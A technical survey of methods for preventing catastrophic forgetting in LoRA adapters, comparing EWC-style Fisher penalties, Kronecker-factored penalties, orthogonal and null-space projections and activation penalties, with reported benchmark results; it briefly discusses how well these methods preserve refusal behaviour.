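The smallest possible adapter has two numbers, a and b, and affects the model only through their product. Suppose earlier training left both at 1, and the penalty is the squared distance from those values. Moving to a = 2 and b = 0.5 keeps the product at 1, so the model doesn't change, but the penalty is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Moving both to 1.1 raises the product by 21%, but the penalty is only 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Fisher weights don't help here, because a and b are equally important at their starting values.

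To first order, the product changes by Δa + Δb, whose square is Δa² + Δb² + 2ΔaΔb. Separate penalties omit the last term, which is the interaction between the factors. Restoring it would lower the penalty on the harmless move from 1.25 to 0.25 and raise the penalty on the harmful one from 0.02 to 0.04. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that penalties on the two factors differ from a penalty on the product except in special cases, such as when only one factor moves.

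Other methods that rely on the gradients of the factors have the same problem. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rewrote trained models, including six LoRA adapters, without changing any predictions, but decisions based on gradients still changed. In the most striking case, Kim rescaled the attention weights of a sentiment classifier and then removed the heads with the smallest gradients from each version. One version kept 94.84% accuracy and the other fell to 50.92%, though their predictions had been identical before pruning.

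Multiplying B by c and dividing A by c leaves the EWC penalty unchanged. A's importance becomes c² times larger, but its movement becomes c times smaller, and the penalty squares that movement. The penalty can change when R mixes the rank components, because the diagonal Fisher approximation then leaves out different interactions between parameters.

*LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of factors also affects Adam, which can update the same product differently depending on how it is factored. Gemma 7B scored 55.50% on grade-school mathematics with the paper's optimizer, which removes this dependence, and 48.37% with Adam.

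A second problem appears at LoRA's usual starting point. If G is the gradient of the log probability with respect to ΔW, the chain rule gives

gradient for A = BᵀG, gradient for B = GAᵀ

Training starts with B = 0, so the gradient for A is zero on every example. A's Fisher importance is therefore also zero, and a penalty computed at this point applies only to B. Later in training, doubling every entry of A would double the weight update BA without increasing the penalty.

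Even so, penalties on the factors can work well. LaLoRA, the method in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, penalises changes in A and B from their starting values and weights each entry by a diagonal Fisher estimate. After plain LoRA training on grade-school mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.9% on three tests of common sense and science and 24.8% on the mathematics task. With LaLoRA at λ = 10⁵, it scored 65.7% and 24.9%, respectively.

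One possible reason is that A barely changes. Yen and colleagues observed that training often changes one factor substantially and leaves the other almost fixed. If A stays near its random starting value, B alone determines the update, and penalising B is enough.

*GAIN* (2026) includes a similar experiment that trains GPT-2 Large with a rank-8 adapter on a sequence of text domains. Plain LoRA reduced error on the new domain by 24.3% but increased error on earlier domains by 11.7%. Adding an EWC penalty on the trainable parameters with λ = 10³ limited that increase to 3.3%, while error on the new domain still fell by 24.1%. With λ = 10⁵, error on the earlier domains also fell, but error on the new domain fell by only 14.7%.

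### EWC-LoRA: penalising the product

Zheng and colleagues' method, EWC-LoRA, penalises BA directly. They designed it for a sequence of tasks, each of which goes through five steps (their paper swaps the letters A and B):

1. Start with B = 0 and random A, as usual.
2. Train A and B on the new task's loss plus (λ/2) Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(BA)ᵢⱼ². F holds one importance for every entry of the full weight matrix.
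3. Run examples of the finished task through the model, take the gradient of the log probability with respect to every entry of the full matrix W, square it and average over the examples.
4. Add the result to the running total: F ← 0.9F + F_new.
5. Merge the adapter by setting W ← W + BA, then discard the task's data.

Any two factor pairs with the same product now receive the same penalty. The zero gradient for A when B is zero doesn't matter either, because the gradient with respect to W is not zero there. With merging, each task starts from the current model, so the penalty measures the distance from the model before that task. Merging also keeps storage constant, however many tasks there are.

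The factor of 0.9 gradually discounts old tasks. Values from 0.3 to 0.9 gave nearly the same results, and only a factor of 0, which discards all tasks except the latest, clearly increased forgetting.

The running total normally starts at zero, so the first task trains without a penalty and nothing protects the base model's existing abilities. This is acceptable in experiments on a sequence of new tasks, but someone who adapts a chat model only once would get no benefit from the penalty. They have to estimate F from the base model's existing behaviour before training.

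Zheng and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. Stability here is the share of each task's best accuracy that remains at the end of training. Plasticity is the accuracy just after learning a task, as a share of the accuracy of a model trained only on that task.

| Penalty | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory |
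|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99% | 87.56% | 98.86% | 0 GB |
| Product, precomputed Fisher | 83.87% | 93.15% | 94.74% | 1 GB |
| A and B separately | 86.41% | 94.23% | 96.47% | 4 GB |
| Product, accumulated Fisher | 87.91% | 94.45% | 97.99% | 6 GB |

Penalising the product instead of the factors raised final accuracy by 1.5 points. Stability differed by no more than the variation between runs, so nearly all of the gain came from plasticity. This fits the small example above, in which separate penalties on the factors discourage harmless changes and so make learning unnecessarily hard.

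The precomputed Fisher probably performed poorly because of the data used to estimate it. Zheng and colleagues computed this F from the ten tasks that the model was about to learn, so the penalty protected the pretrained model's untrained responses to those tasks. They suggest a different reason, that estimating F on the pretrained model brings in irrelevant directions from the frozen weights. But they also prove that the gradients with respect to W and ΔW are identical, so frozen weights can't be the reason. Anyone who adapts a model once must also compute F in advance, but an F computed from behaviour worth keeping would not have this problem.

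EWC-LoRA had the highest final accuracy on three of four image benchmarks, ahead of methods that give each task its own adapter. On the fourth, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renderings of objects, it scored 72.86%, while the best method scored 78.72%.

In smaller tests on language, Zheng and colleagues trained two models on four text classification tasks in three orders, and compared EWC-LoRA with O-LoRA, which keeps each new adapter orthogonal to earlier ones. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.39% and O-LoRA 75.01%, though O-LoRA was slightly ahead in one of the orders. With LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, the averages were 63.08% and 60.01%. The results do not include plain LoRA, so they don't show how much forgetting the penalty prevented in language models.

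Most of the evidence for EWC-LoRA comes from image classification. None of the experiments tested refusals or any other safety behaviour, and none measured whether the instruction-tuned LLaMA model could still follow instructions afterwards.

### Memory and the strength of the penalty

With the penalty, training took 10 minutes 31 seconds per CIFAR-100 task, compared with 10 minutes 22 seconds for plain LoRA, and memory use rose from about 18 GB to 24 GB. The image model was small, however, and the size of F grows with the base model rather than the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, F has 128 times as many entries as a rank-16 adapter. If the adapter covers all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model, F takes up to 32 GB at 32 bits per entry, which cancels much of the memory saved by using a 4-bit base model.

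Wan and Zhao (2026) report in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization* that computing the Fisher importances for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, took up to 22 hours on an A800 GPU and 23 GB of storage. They propose a cruder method that ranks weights by average gradient size, freezes the important ones and trains the rest. Much of the computing time for Fisher importances may be unnecessary, although storing them would still take as much space. Chen and Garner estimated EWC importances for a 350-million-parameter model from 20 examples instead of 20,000, and the penalty preserved the model's performance on old text equally well.

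The right strength λ varies by orders of magnitude between papers because it depends on the scale of F. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 10 to 10¹⁰ and found that 10⁷ worked well on all their image datasets. Chen and Garner settled on 10⁴ for both of their language models. A value from one paper is a poor guide to another setup, so it is safer to try powers of ten and compare the runs at equal performance on the new task.

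### Estimating importance

In the derivation from KL divergence, outputs are drawn from the model's own predictions. Averaging over all possible outputs gives the exact Fisher, but this takes a lot of computation for a language model because the vocabulary is so large. Sampling an output from the model's predictions takes less computation and gives an unbiased estimate. Many implementations instead use the correct answer in the dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that this remains common in continual learning, although optimization researchers have warned against treating the empirical Fisher as a substitute for the exact one. The usual defence is that the two should agree once the model's predictions match the data.

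EWC's estimate of a weight's importance can be least accurate where the model is most confident. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that the gradient almost vanishes when a model gives the correct answer with high probability, so EWC assigns very little importance to the weights behind that answer.

To see what this could mean for safety training, suppose a model refuses a request with probability p and otherwise complies, and a single score sets p. The empirical Fisher for that score is (1 − p)² and the exact Fisher is p(1 − p). When p is 50%, both are 0.25. When p is 99.9%, the exact Fisher is about 0.001 and the empirical Fisher is 0.000001. A refusal with 99.9% probability therefore contributes about 250 times less to the exact Fisher than one with 50% probability, and 250,000 times less to the empirical Fisher.

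The quadratic approximation with the exact Fisher is accurate for very small changes, because a slight shift in the score barely affects a firm refusal, but it is far too low for large ones. If fine-tuning cut the probability of refusal from 99.9% to 50%, the true KL divergence would be about 0.69. The approximation gives 0.024 with the exact Fisher and 0.00002 with the empirical one. A penalty based on either could be too small to stop the model from losing the refusal.

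*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) also argues that a small gradient today doesn't make an old behaviour unimportant. It divides each example's contribution by the size of its output gradient, so that confident examples count as much as uncertain ones. The division needs a small constant for stability, so examples with gradients well below that constant still have little influence.

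It is less clear how much the choice between the exact and empirical Fisher matters in ordinary use. In Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, the exact Fisher from 500 random images gave 88.28% final accuracy and the empirical Fisher gave 87.91%, a difference within the variation between runs. The best λ was 10⁵ for the exact version and 10⁷ for the empirical one, so a fair comparison requires tuning λ separately for each.

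### Uniform penalties

The simplest alternative gives every weight the same importance and needs no old data. It has two versions, both often called L2 regularization. Chen and Garner penalise the size of the product ΔW. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), which studies forgetting in a LoRA-trained search model for AI agents, instead penalises the distance of the LoRA parameters from their initial values. LoRA usually starts with A random and B at zero, so this second version pulls A toward its random starting values, even though any A gives the base model when B is zero. Ordinary weight decay on A and B makes more sense, because it pulls ΔW toward zero and so pulls the model toward the base model.

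Uniform penalties reduce forgetting, but they interfere more with learning the new task. In the LaLoRA experiments, the uniform version that learned as much mathematics as plain LoRA scored 63.3% on old abilities, while LaLoRA scored 65.7% with the same amount of learning. A stronger uniform penalty also reached 65.7%, but the score on the new task fell from 24.8% to 18.4%.

The penalty strength is no easier to set without Fisher weights. *EVAF* (Han, 2026) used a uniform anchor, which penalises all weight changes equally, in a system that writes selected experiences from a long interaction into a LoRA adapter. Settings tuned on GPT-2 led to catastrophic forgetting in larger models. A scaling rule gave workable settings for Qwen3-1.7B but failed on Mistral-7B, where the system made the model worse on the text it was meant to learn.

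A compromise is to vary the penalty's strength by layer. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, found that general world knowledge sits mostly in a model's lower layers and task knowledge in its higher ones. They therefore penalise the LoRA weights more strongly in the lower layers, and report better performance on new tasks and less forgetting than with plain LoRA. The method adds little computation and needs no Fisher estimate during training. However, their finding concerns factual knowledge. Refusals or instruction following may depend on different layers, and L2-LoRA protects them least if they depend on the higher ones.

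### Kronecker-factored penalties

A richer approximation keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, introduced it as a remedy for forgetting, and with it a network kept over 90% accuracy across 50 versions of a digit recognition task. For each layer, the method stores two matrices. C_in is the average of xxᵀ over old inputs x to the layer, and C_out is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. The penalty is

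trace(C_out ΔW C_in ΔWᵀ)

The name comes from the Kronecker product of the two matrices, which approximates the layer's full Fisher matrix. In the example with two weights, every entry of C_in is 1 and C_out is 1. The penalty is then 4 for the change (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), which are the correct values.

LoRA also makes the penalty cheaper to compute. Substituting ΔW = BA turns it into

trace((BᵀC_out B)(A C_in Aᵀ))

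Both brackets are r by r, so training never has to form the full update. For a square matrix, C_in and C_out together take twice as much memory as a diagonal Fisher.

Chen and Garner compared the three kinds of penalty on OPT-350M, a small language model, with rank-16 adapters on its attention layers. They applied each penalty to the product, measured from the base model, which corresponds to adapting a model once. They trained the model either to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) or to predict Wikipedia text (WikiText-103). They then measured perplexity on text like that used in pretraining, where the base model scored 15.40.

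| Penalty | MNLI accuracy | Old-text perplexity after MNLI | WikiText-103 perplexity | Old-text perplexity after WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.33% | 523.7 | 15.21 | 31.74 |
| Uniform | 83.35% | 33.65 | 15.95 | 20.61 |
| EWC | 83.67% | 18.67 | 15.80 | 16.87 |
| Kronecker-factored | 84.21% | 17.24 | 15.60 | 16.08 |

The 523.7 figure is inflated because the model learned MNLI through a separate classifier, as in Fawi's experiment. The WikiText-103 results don't have this problem, and the methods rank in the same order. EWC removed about 90% of the increase in perplexity and only slightly reduced learning. The uniform penalty didn't match EWC at any strength Chen and Garner tried on MNLI. Making it ten times stronger lowered accuracy to 81.51% and left old-text perplexity at about 34.

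The Kronecker version's advantage over EWC was smaller on OPT-1.3B after MNLI, where perplexity on old text was 11.45 with the Kronecker version and 11.72 with EWC. The advantage was larger when Chen and Garner adapted a speech synthesizer to one speaker's voice and measured how well it could still imitate others. The similarity score for other speakers was 0.293 before training and 0.203 after plain LoRA. It was 0.224 with EWC and 0.280 with the Kronecker version, with almost the same performance on the new voice.

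The Kronecker version needs more data. After training on MNLI, its perplexity on the old text was 17.24 with 20,000 examples, 17.60 with 200, and 21.39 with 20, the last of which was worse than EWC's.

In LaLoRA's experiments, a Kronecker-factored penalty did no better than the diagonal one. It was applied to A and B separately, and the LaLoRA analysis shows that the approximation then reduces to a much simpler one that treats all the rank components alike. Handling A and B separately also takes a lot of memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that one of the two Kronecker matrices for each factor is about as large as the original weight matrix, so its method, which aims at better-calibrated confidence, compresses that matrix. The Kronecker-factored penalty seems worth the trouble only when it acts on the product of A and B.

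### When the original data is missing

Chen and Garner could estimate weight importances from OPT's pretraining text because much of it is public. Most developers of chat models publish neither their pretraining text nor the conversations they used to teach instruction following and refusals, so users have to find substitute data.

LaLoRA estimates importance from public benchmarks. In the main experiments, it used one small batch from each of the three benchmarks also used to measure forgetting, which makes the test easier than real use. But it still reduced forgetting on all three when it estimated importance from only one of them, the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande. Its developers also suggest using open collections of web text such as FineWeb, which probably overlap with companies' training data. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* estimates importance from a pool of anchor examples.

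Such substitutes work only for behaviour they bring out. LaLoRA strongly suppressed changes to the 10% of adapter weights with the highest importance and mostly changed weights with low importance. If none of the examples contains a harmful request, weights that matter only for refusals will look unimportant, and the penalty could steer training toward changing them.

The exact Fisher can be computed from inputs alone, without the original answers, because the base model generates the outputs. A user without access to a company's safety data can write or download harmful requests, let the base model respond, and compute the importances from its refusals. Fisher-based safety methods depend heavily on the choice of these prompts. The same approach works for instruction following, using a varied set of ordinary requests.

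The LaLoRA paper proposes that companies publish a precomputed summary of weight importance with each open model, after a privacy review. Users could then apply a penalty based on the real training data without seeing that data or needing a substitute for it. For EWC-LoRA, the summary would have to cover the full weight matrices, which would make it about as large as the model.

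## Restricting the directions an adapter can use

A hard constraint builds the LoRA update so that it cannot change the layer's output for certain inputs, however long training lasts. Unlike EWC, it has no penalty strength to tune, but the user still has to choose which inputs to protect. The three usual sources for that choice give quite different protection.

### Making an update ignore chosen inputs

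Suppose that all the inputs a layer receives during some old behaviour lie in a small subspace. Let the columns of Q be unit vectors at right angles to each other that span this subspace, so QᵀQ = I. Multiplying a vector by I − QQᵀ removes the part of it that lies in the subspace. The constrained update is

ΔW = BA(I − QQᵀ)

Any protected input has the form x = Qc, and

(I − QQᵀ)Qc = Qc − Q(QᵀQ)c = Qc − Qc = 0

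So ΔWx = 0 for any A and B, and the layer gives its old output. The constraint amounts to replacing A with A(I − QQᵀ), so the update still has rank at most r and merges into the weights as usual. If the same holds in every layer, the first layer's output is unchanged, so the second layer receives its old input, and so on through the model.

For a two-dimensional example, let Q = (1, 0)ᵀ, which protects the first coordinate. Suppose training produces an update with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4). The projection sets the first column to zero, which leaves rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). The projected update does not change the output for the input (5, 0), whereas the original update would shift it by (10, 5).

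Suppose a real example of the old behaviour is (5, 0.2), which lies slightly outside the span. The projected update shifts its output by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. That is far less than the 12.1 without projection, but it has no upper bound. If training made the second column ten times larger, the shift would be ten times larger too.

If the new task's inputs look like (5, 1), the adapter can respond only to the 1, so it needs large weights in the second column to have much effect, and training may well produce them. Leaks therefore tend to be larger when the new inputs overlap more with the protected subspace. If the new inputs lie entirely inside the subspace, the adapter cannot learn from them.

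A projection on the left, (I − UUᵀ)BA, is weaker. It stops the update from changing the layer's output along the directions in U, but the update can still change the output for old inputs in other directions.

### Directions from earlier adapters

O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, designed for sequences of tasks, takes its protected directions from earlier adapters. It trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones, and pushes the new one away from them. In the usual lettering, which *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) also uses, the constraint for every earlier task i is

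BᵢᵀBₜ = 0

This restricts only output directions, so the new adapter still changes the layer's output on an old input x by BₜAₜx. Wang and colleagues assume that the earlier adapters capture the gradient directions of the old tasks. If so, a small change orthogonal to those directions leaves the old loss unchanged to first order, though a larger change can still raise it. O-LoRA enforces the constraint through a penalty, so the penalty's strength still has to be tuned. Wang and colleagues used strengths from 0.02 to 5 on sequences of 15 tasks.

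With the language model T5-large, they compared O-LoRA with two simpler versions of LoRA by average accuracy after the last task:

| Method | Short sequence | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| New adapter per task, no constraint | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Separate model per task | 70.0% | 78.1% |

Most of the gain over a shared adapter came from freezing old adapters and adding new ones. Orthogonality added another 8 to 9 points.

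O-LoRA also preserved more of an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B's general knowledge. The model's score on multiple-choice questions fell from 37.5% to 33.6% with O-LoRA, and to 28.6% with new adapters that lacked the constraint. However, someone who adapts a model only once usually has no earlier adapter to supply the directions O-LoRA needs.

The constraint doesn't always help. On ten image classification tasks, Steele measured 12.9% forgetting with O-LoRA and 13.5% with plain LoRA, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). The gradient directions of different tasks were already about 60° apart under plain LoRA, and Steele concludes that orthogonality helps only when tasks overlap more than this. But O-LoRA raised the angle by less than one degree, so it's also possible that the penalty had little effect.

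Forcing every new adapter away from the earlier ones also prevents reuse when tasks could share directions. *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter for each new image task, then uses a short second stage to learn a single on/off switch that determines whether the adapter is kept. The method used 20 to 70% fewer adapters with about the same accuracy. On one 20-task sequence, six or seven adapters did as well as twenty.

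### Directions from the base weights

OPLoRA needs neither earlier adapters nor old data. Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, take the singular vectors of each weight matrix that have the largest singular values, on the assumption that these hold the most important knowledge. With the top k output directions in U and the top k input directions in V, the update is

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)BA(I − VVᵀ)

They prove that the new matrix W′ keeps the top k pieces of the original matrix exactly, so W′vⱼ = σⱼuⱼ still holds for each of them. This requires both projections, because without the one on the right the adapter would add BAvⱼ, minus its part along U, to σⱼuⱼ.

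OPLoRA's guarantee applies only to the weights, and its link to the model's behaviour is an assumption. Training can still add a component in the unprotected space with a larger singular value than the protected ones, so OPLoRA doesn't rule out the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting.

The measured benefits were mostly small. After LLaMA-2-7B trained on mathematics, OPLoRA with k = 128 scored 67.3% on easy science questions, while plain LoRA scored 62.2%. OPLoRA also scored higher on the new task, grade-school mathematics, with 49.4% against 44.9%. But on two other tests of old abilities, it beat plain LoRA by less than a point. After training on common-sense questions, it beat plain LoRA by 0.2 to 0.8 points on mathematics, code and reading, and with k = 16 all three scores were the same as plain LoRA's. Xiong and Xie give no scores for the untouched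 models, so it isn't clear how much forgetting there was to prevent. The projections lengthened one training run from 5 hours 13 minutes to 6 hours 12 minutes.

### Directions from the activations of the old behaviour

The derivation of ΔWx = 0 suggests a more direct source for Q, namely the inputs that each layer receives while the model performs the old behaviour. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) gives a further reason to use them. If δᵢ is the gradient at the layer's output for input xᵢ, the gradient for the weights is

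G = Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ

Every row of G is a combination of the inputs, so plain gradient descent changes a layer's response only along directions that occur in its training inputs. The method stores the main input directions of each old task and removes them from later gradients.

*InfLoRA* (2024) applies this idea to adapters. Before training starts, it chooses the subspace in which a new adapter can work, so that the new task does not interfere with the old ones. This can take a lot of memory, and Steele's attempt to run it failed with out-of-memory errors.

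Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, tested directly whether activations are a better source than weights. They ran 500 to 1,000 examples of the old task through the model, without needing the answers, and recorded the inputs to each layer. With these inputs as the rows of X, Q holds the 16 leading eigenvectors of XᵀX/N, where N is the number of recorded tokens. The full update is

ΔW = (I − U₁U₁ᵀ)M(I − QQᵀ) + U₂DV₂ᵀ

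U₁ holds the 100 leading output directions of the original weights, U₂ and V₂ hold the remaining singular vectors, and D is a trained diagonal matrix. The second term can change the output for protected inputs, so the full method does not impose a hard constraint. A stricter version without that term gave almost the same results. Because M is full-rank, the main experiments train about as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

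Zhou and Xie trained Qwen3-1.7B to translate between English and Chinese. They then trained it on COGS, where the task is to turn sentences into logical forms, and measured how much worse it became at predicting translations. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | COGS accuracy | Translation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before COGS training | – | 4.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 4.74 |
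| EWC | 98.8% | 4.77 |
| Distillation from the old model | 92.1% | 4.39 |
| Weight-derived directions | 98.9% | 4.86 |
| Activation-derived directions, strict | 98.6% | 4.39 |
| Fora | 98.7% | 4.39 |

The strict version differs from the weight-derived one only in its right-hand projection, so comparing them isolates the effect of that projection. Average perplexities varied by about 0.2 between runs, but the activation-derived version had the lower perplexity in all five runs, by 0.40 to 0.52. The practical effect was smaller than one would expect from the perplexities. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of overlap with reference translations, Fora scored 0.414 and weight-derived directions scored 0.405.

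The pattern held in two other experiments. When the model learned grade-school mathematics, translation perplexity stayed at 4.35 with Fora and rose to 4.42 with weight-derived directions. When a mathematics model learned translation instead, its mathematics score fell from 49.7% to 48.8% with Fora and to 47.1% with weight-derived directions, though Fora's translations were slightly worse.

Zhou and Xie argue that large singular values show where a weight matrix is large, which may not be where a particular ability is active. The results fit this argument, but it's less clear that Q captures anything specific to translation or mathematics. Protecting 4 directions worked about as well as protecting 64. Zhou and Xie computed Q without subtracting the average activation, so its leading directions may mostly reflect what all text has in common. They plan to compare Q with random directions, but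 directions taken from unrelated text would better test whether Q is specific to a task.

The results for actual adapters are weaker. At rank 16, Fora with BA in place of M kept translation perplexity at 4.38, compared with 4.54 for both plain LoRA and OPLoRA. COGS accuracy was 94.5% with Fora, 95.4% with LoRA and 94.4% with OPLoRA. But the low-rank Fora figures come from three runs, compared with five for the other two, and the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. CorDA, which uses activations only to choose an adapter's starting values, also scored 4.38. So did DoRA, which has no protection against forgetting, and it reached 96.9% on COGS with about twice as many trainable parameters. Activation-derived directions look promising for LoRA, but these tests don't show that a hard constraint is necessary.

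### Protecting almost every direction

Protecting directions derived from the weights works much better when they cover nearly the whole matrix. Subspace Tuning (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Continual Learning*) uses the same two-sided projection as OPLoRA but protects the top 99% of singular directions. It trains the full weights rather than an adapter, but in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix only 41 directions remain free on each side, so the update has rank at most 41 until the method recomputes the directions.

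The method projects the optimizer's step because projecting the gradient is not enough with Adam. Suppose the allowed direction is (3, 1) and the protected one is (1, −3). A gradient of (3, 1) lies entirely along the allowed direction, but Adam divides each entry by its own recent size. Its first step is therefore proportional to about (1, 1), and a fifth of that step's squared length lies along the protected direction. When Chavan and colleagues projected only the gradients on a small Qwen model, 69% of the final weight change lay outside the allowed space. Projecting the steps kept the change within it. OPLoRA and the low-rank version of Fora avoid this problem because the projections are part of the update itself.

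Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. Its old abilities were measured by its average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Method | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| OPLoRA, original settings | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| OPLoRA, 99% protected | 74.8% | 73.1% |
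| Subspace Tuning, fixed directions | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Subspace Tuning, directions recomputed every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |

Programming benefited most. The base model scored 91.5%, and full fine-tuning cut its score to between 0% and 36.6%, depending on the domain. With fixed directions, Subspace Tuning kept the score above 90% in all four domains. Instruction following fell from 85.6% to between 11.6% and 46.2% with full fine-tuning, but stayed above 80% with Subspace Tuning. In the OPLoRA rows, which matter more for adapter users, protecting 99% of directions instead of at most 128 recovered 10 points of old ability with no loss on the new tasks.

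Some of this retention came from learning less. In pathology and medicine, Subspace Tuning with fixed directions scored lower on the new task than the base model. Recomputing the singular vectors from the current weights every 10 steps lets the adapter use new directions, and that version beat the base model in all four domains. But it protects the original model less, because some of the new directions were originally protected.

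Larger models forgot less under the constraint. After five passes through the science data, scores on old abilities fell by 8.0 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 0.9 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. With full fine-tuning, they fell by 30.4 and 37.7 points. In the same paper, a KL penalty toward the base model did not match the constraint's results. However, Chavan and colleagues used the same learning rate for most methods instead of tuning it for each. On the finance data, full fine-tuning at the lowest rate they tried achieved the highest new-task scores, so its poor results elsewhere may be partly due to the learning rate.

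These results are consistent with Fora's. The weight-derived version in that comparison protected only 100 directions per matrix, so it could easily have missed the ones that translation depends on. A set that covers 99% of the matrix will include most of the directions that any ability depends on. In a test on the finance data, old abilities improved steadily as the protected share grew.

### Leakage as tasks accumulate

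A small leak matters more when there is more to protect. Li, Zeng and Tang (2026), in *PaLoRA*, model what happens when rounding errors and imperfect projections let each training step disturb old knowledge. Let R be the effective rank of all past updates, roughly the number of directions they use. If the learning rate is η and each step is divided by s, the expected increase in old-task loss per step is

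η²RΓ²/(2s²)

where Γ² measures the average damage per direction. Progress on the new task is proportional to 1/s. Limiting the damage per step to c times the average damage that an undivided step does along one direction gives

s = √(R/c)

When past updates use four times as many directions, the steps should therefore be half as large. A fixed small learning rate doesn't adjust for this.

Before each new task, PaLoRA merges the past updates and drops their weakest singular directions to estimate R. It then projects the gradient for A away from the remaining directions and divides the gradient for B by √(R/c). Adam largely cancels a constant rescaling of gradients, so Adam users should scale the learning rate instead.

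On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues measured how final accuracy changed when they split the same 100 classes into more tasks:

| Method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pretrained model | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Plain LoRA | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| InfLoRA | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| PaLoRA | 91.0% | 89.0% |

With 50 tasks, InfLoRA did no better than unprotected LoRA, and both did worse than not training at all. PaLoRA lost only two points. It also adds a loss term that helps separate classes, but accuracy with 50 tasks was 88.2% in a run without that term. In a separate test on harder images, the square root worked better than four other powers of R. The theory covers a single linear layer, and all the experiments use image classification, so it's unclear how well the rule works for language models.

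### Where the protection fails

**Free directions run out.** A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 independent directions. If each old behaviour uses 128 separate directions, 32 behaviours use up all of them. The shortage can appear much sooner. When Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science questions, protecting 99% of directions left too little room to learn the task, so they had to lower the share to 90%.

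**The calibration inputs may not cover the behaviour.** Calibration examples without harmful requests may leave refusals unprotected, as with EWC's importance weights, so null-space methods designed to preserve refusals compute their directions from harmful prompts. Even with the right prompts, protecting only the directions with the most activation can leave out a weak but important one. In the two-dimensional example, the output shifted even though 99.8% of the squared length of (5, 0.2) lay in the protected direction.

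**Later layers receive shifted inputs.** Fora computes Q from the model before training on the new task. If an early layer leaks, later layers receive inputs that the original model never produced, and these may lie outside their protected subspaces. Attention can also shift later layers' inputs, because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. Suppose a user pastes in a drilling report and then makes a harmful request. The adapter changes the report's activations, as it should, and attention carries those changes into the request's activations. These may then leave the protected subspace, even if they would have stayed inside it without the report.

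## Penalising changes in activations

A hard projection can stop one layer's update from responding to a chosen input, but it cannot stop the layers below from sending a different input. The soft alternative is to run the same text through the base model and the adapted model and penalise the difference between their internal vectors:

L = L_new + λ(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − hₗ⁰(x)‖²

L_new is the error on the new task, N is the number of texts, and hₗ⁰(x) and hₗ(x) are the activations of the base and adapted models at layer l. Switching off the adapter gives the base model's activations, so training needs an extra forward pass but no second copy of the model.

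Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, splits the change in a layer's output into two parts. If the layer's weights go from W₀ to W′ = W₀ + ΔW and its input goes from x to x′, then

W′x′ − W₀x = ΔWx + W′(x′ − x)

An activation penalty covers both terms, whereas a projection removes only the first. If the input hasn't changed, the second term is zero and the average penalty is trace(ΔW C_in ΔWᵀ), which is the Kronecker-factored penalty with C_out replaced by the identity matrix. A plain activation penalty therefore accounts for which inputs matter but treats all output directions as equally important.

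### Close in features, further away in weights

*Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a penalty of this kind called LDIFS. It joins the activations from several layers into one long vector Φ(x) and adds the average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ⁰(x)‖² over the new training images to the loss. Preserving only the last layer's activations did not work well.

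They fully fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder and compared LDIFS with a uniform penalty on weight changes. After training on photographs of house numbers, average accuracy on eight other datasets fell by 8.7 points with no penalty, 2.1 with the weight penalty and 0.3 with LDIFS. Accuracy on the house numbers was 97.5% with no penalty, 96.5% with the weight penalty and 97.0% with LDIFS.

LDIFS kept the model's features closest to the original's, but its weights moved further than under the weight penalty, though less than with no penalty. This is possible because, as with LoRA updates, the size of a weight change doesn't determine its effect on activations. A uniform weight penalty therefore also discourages harmless changes.

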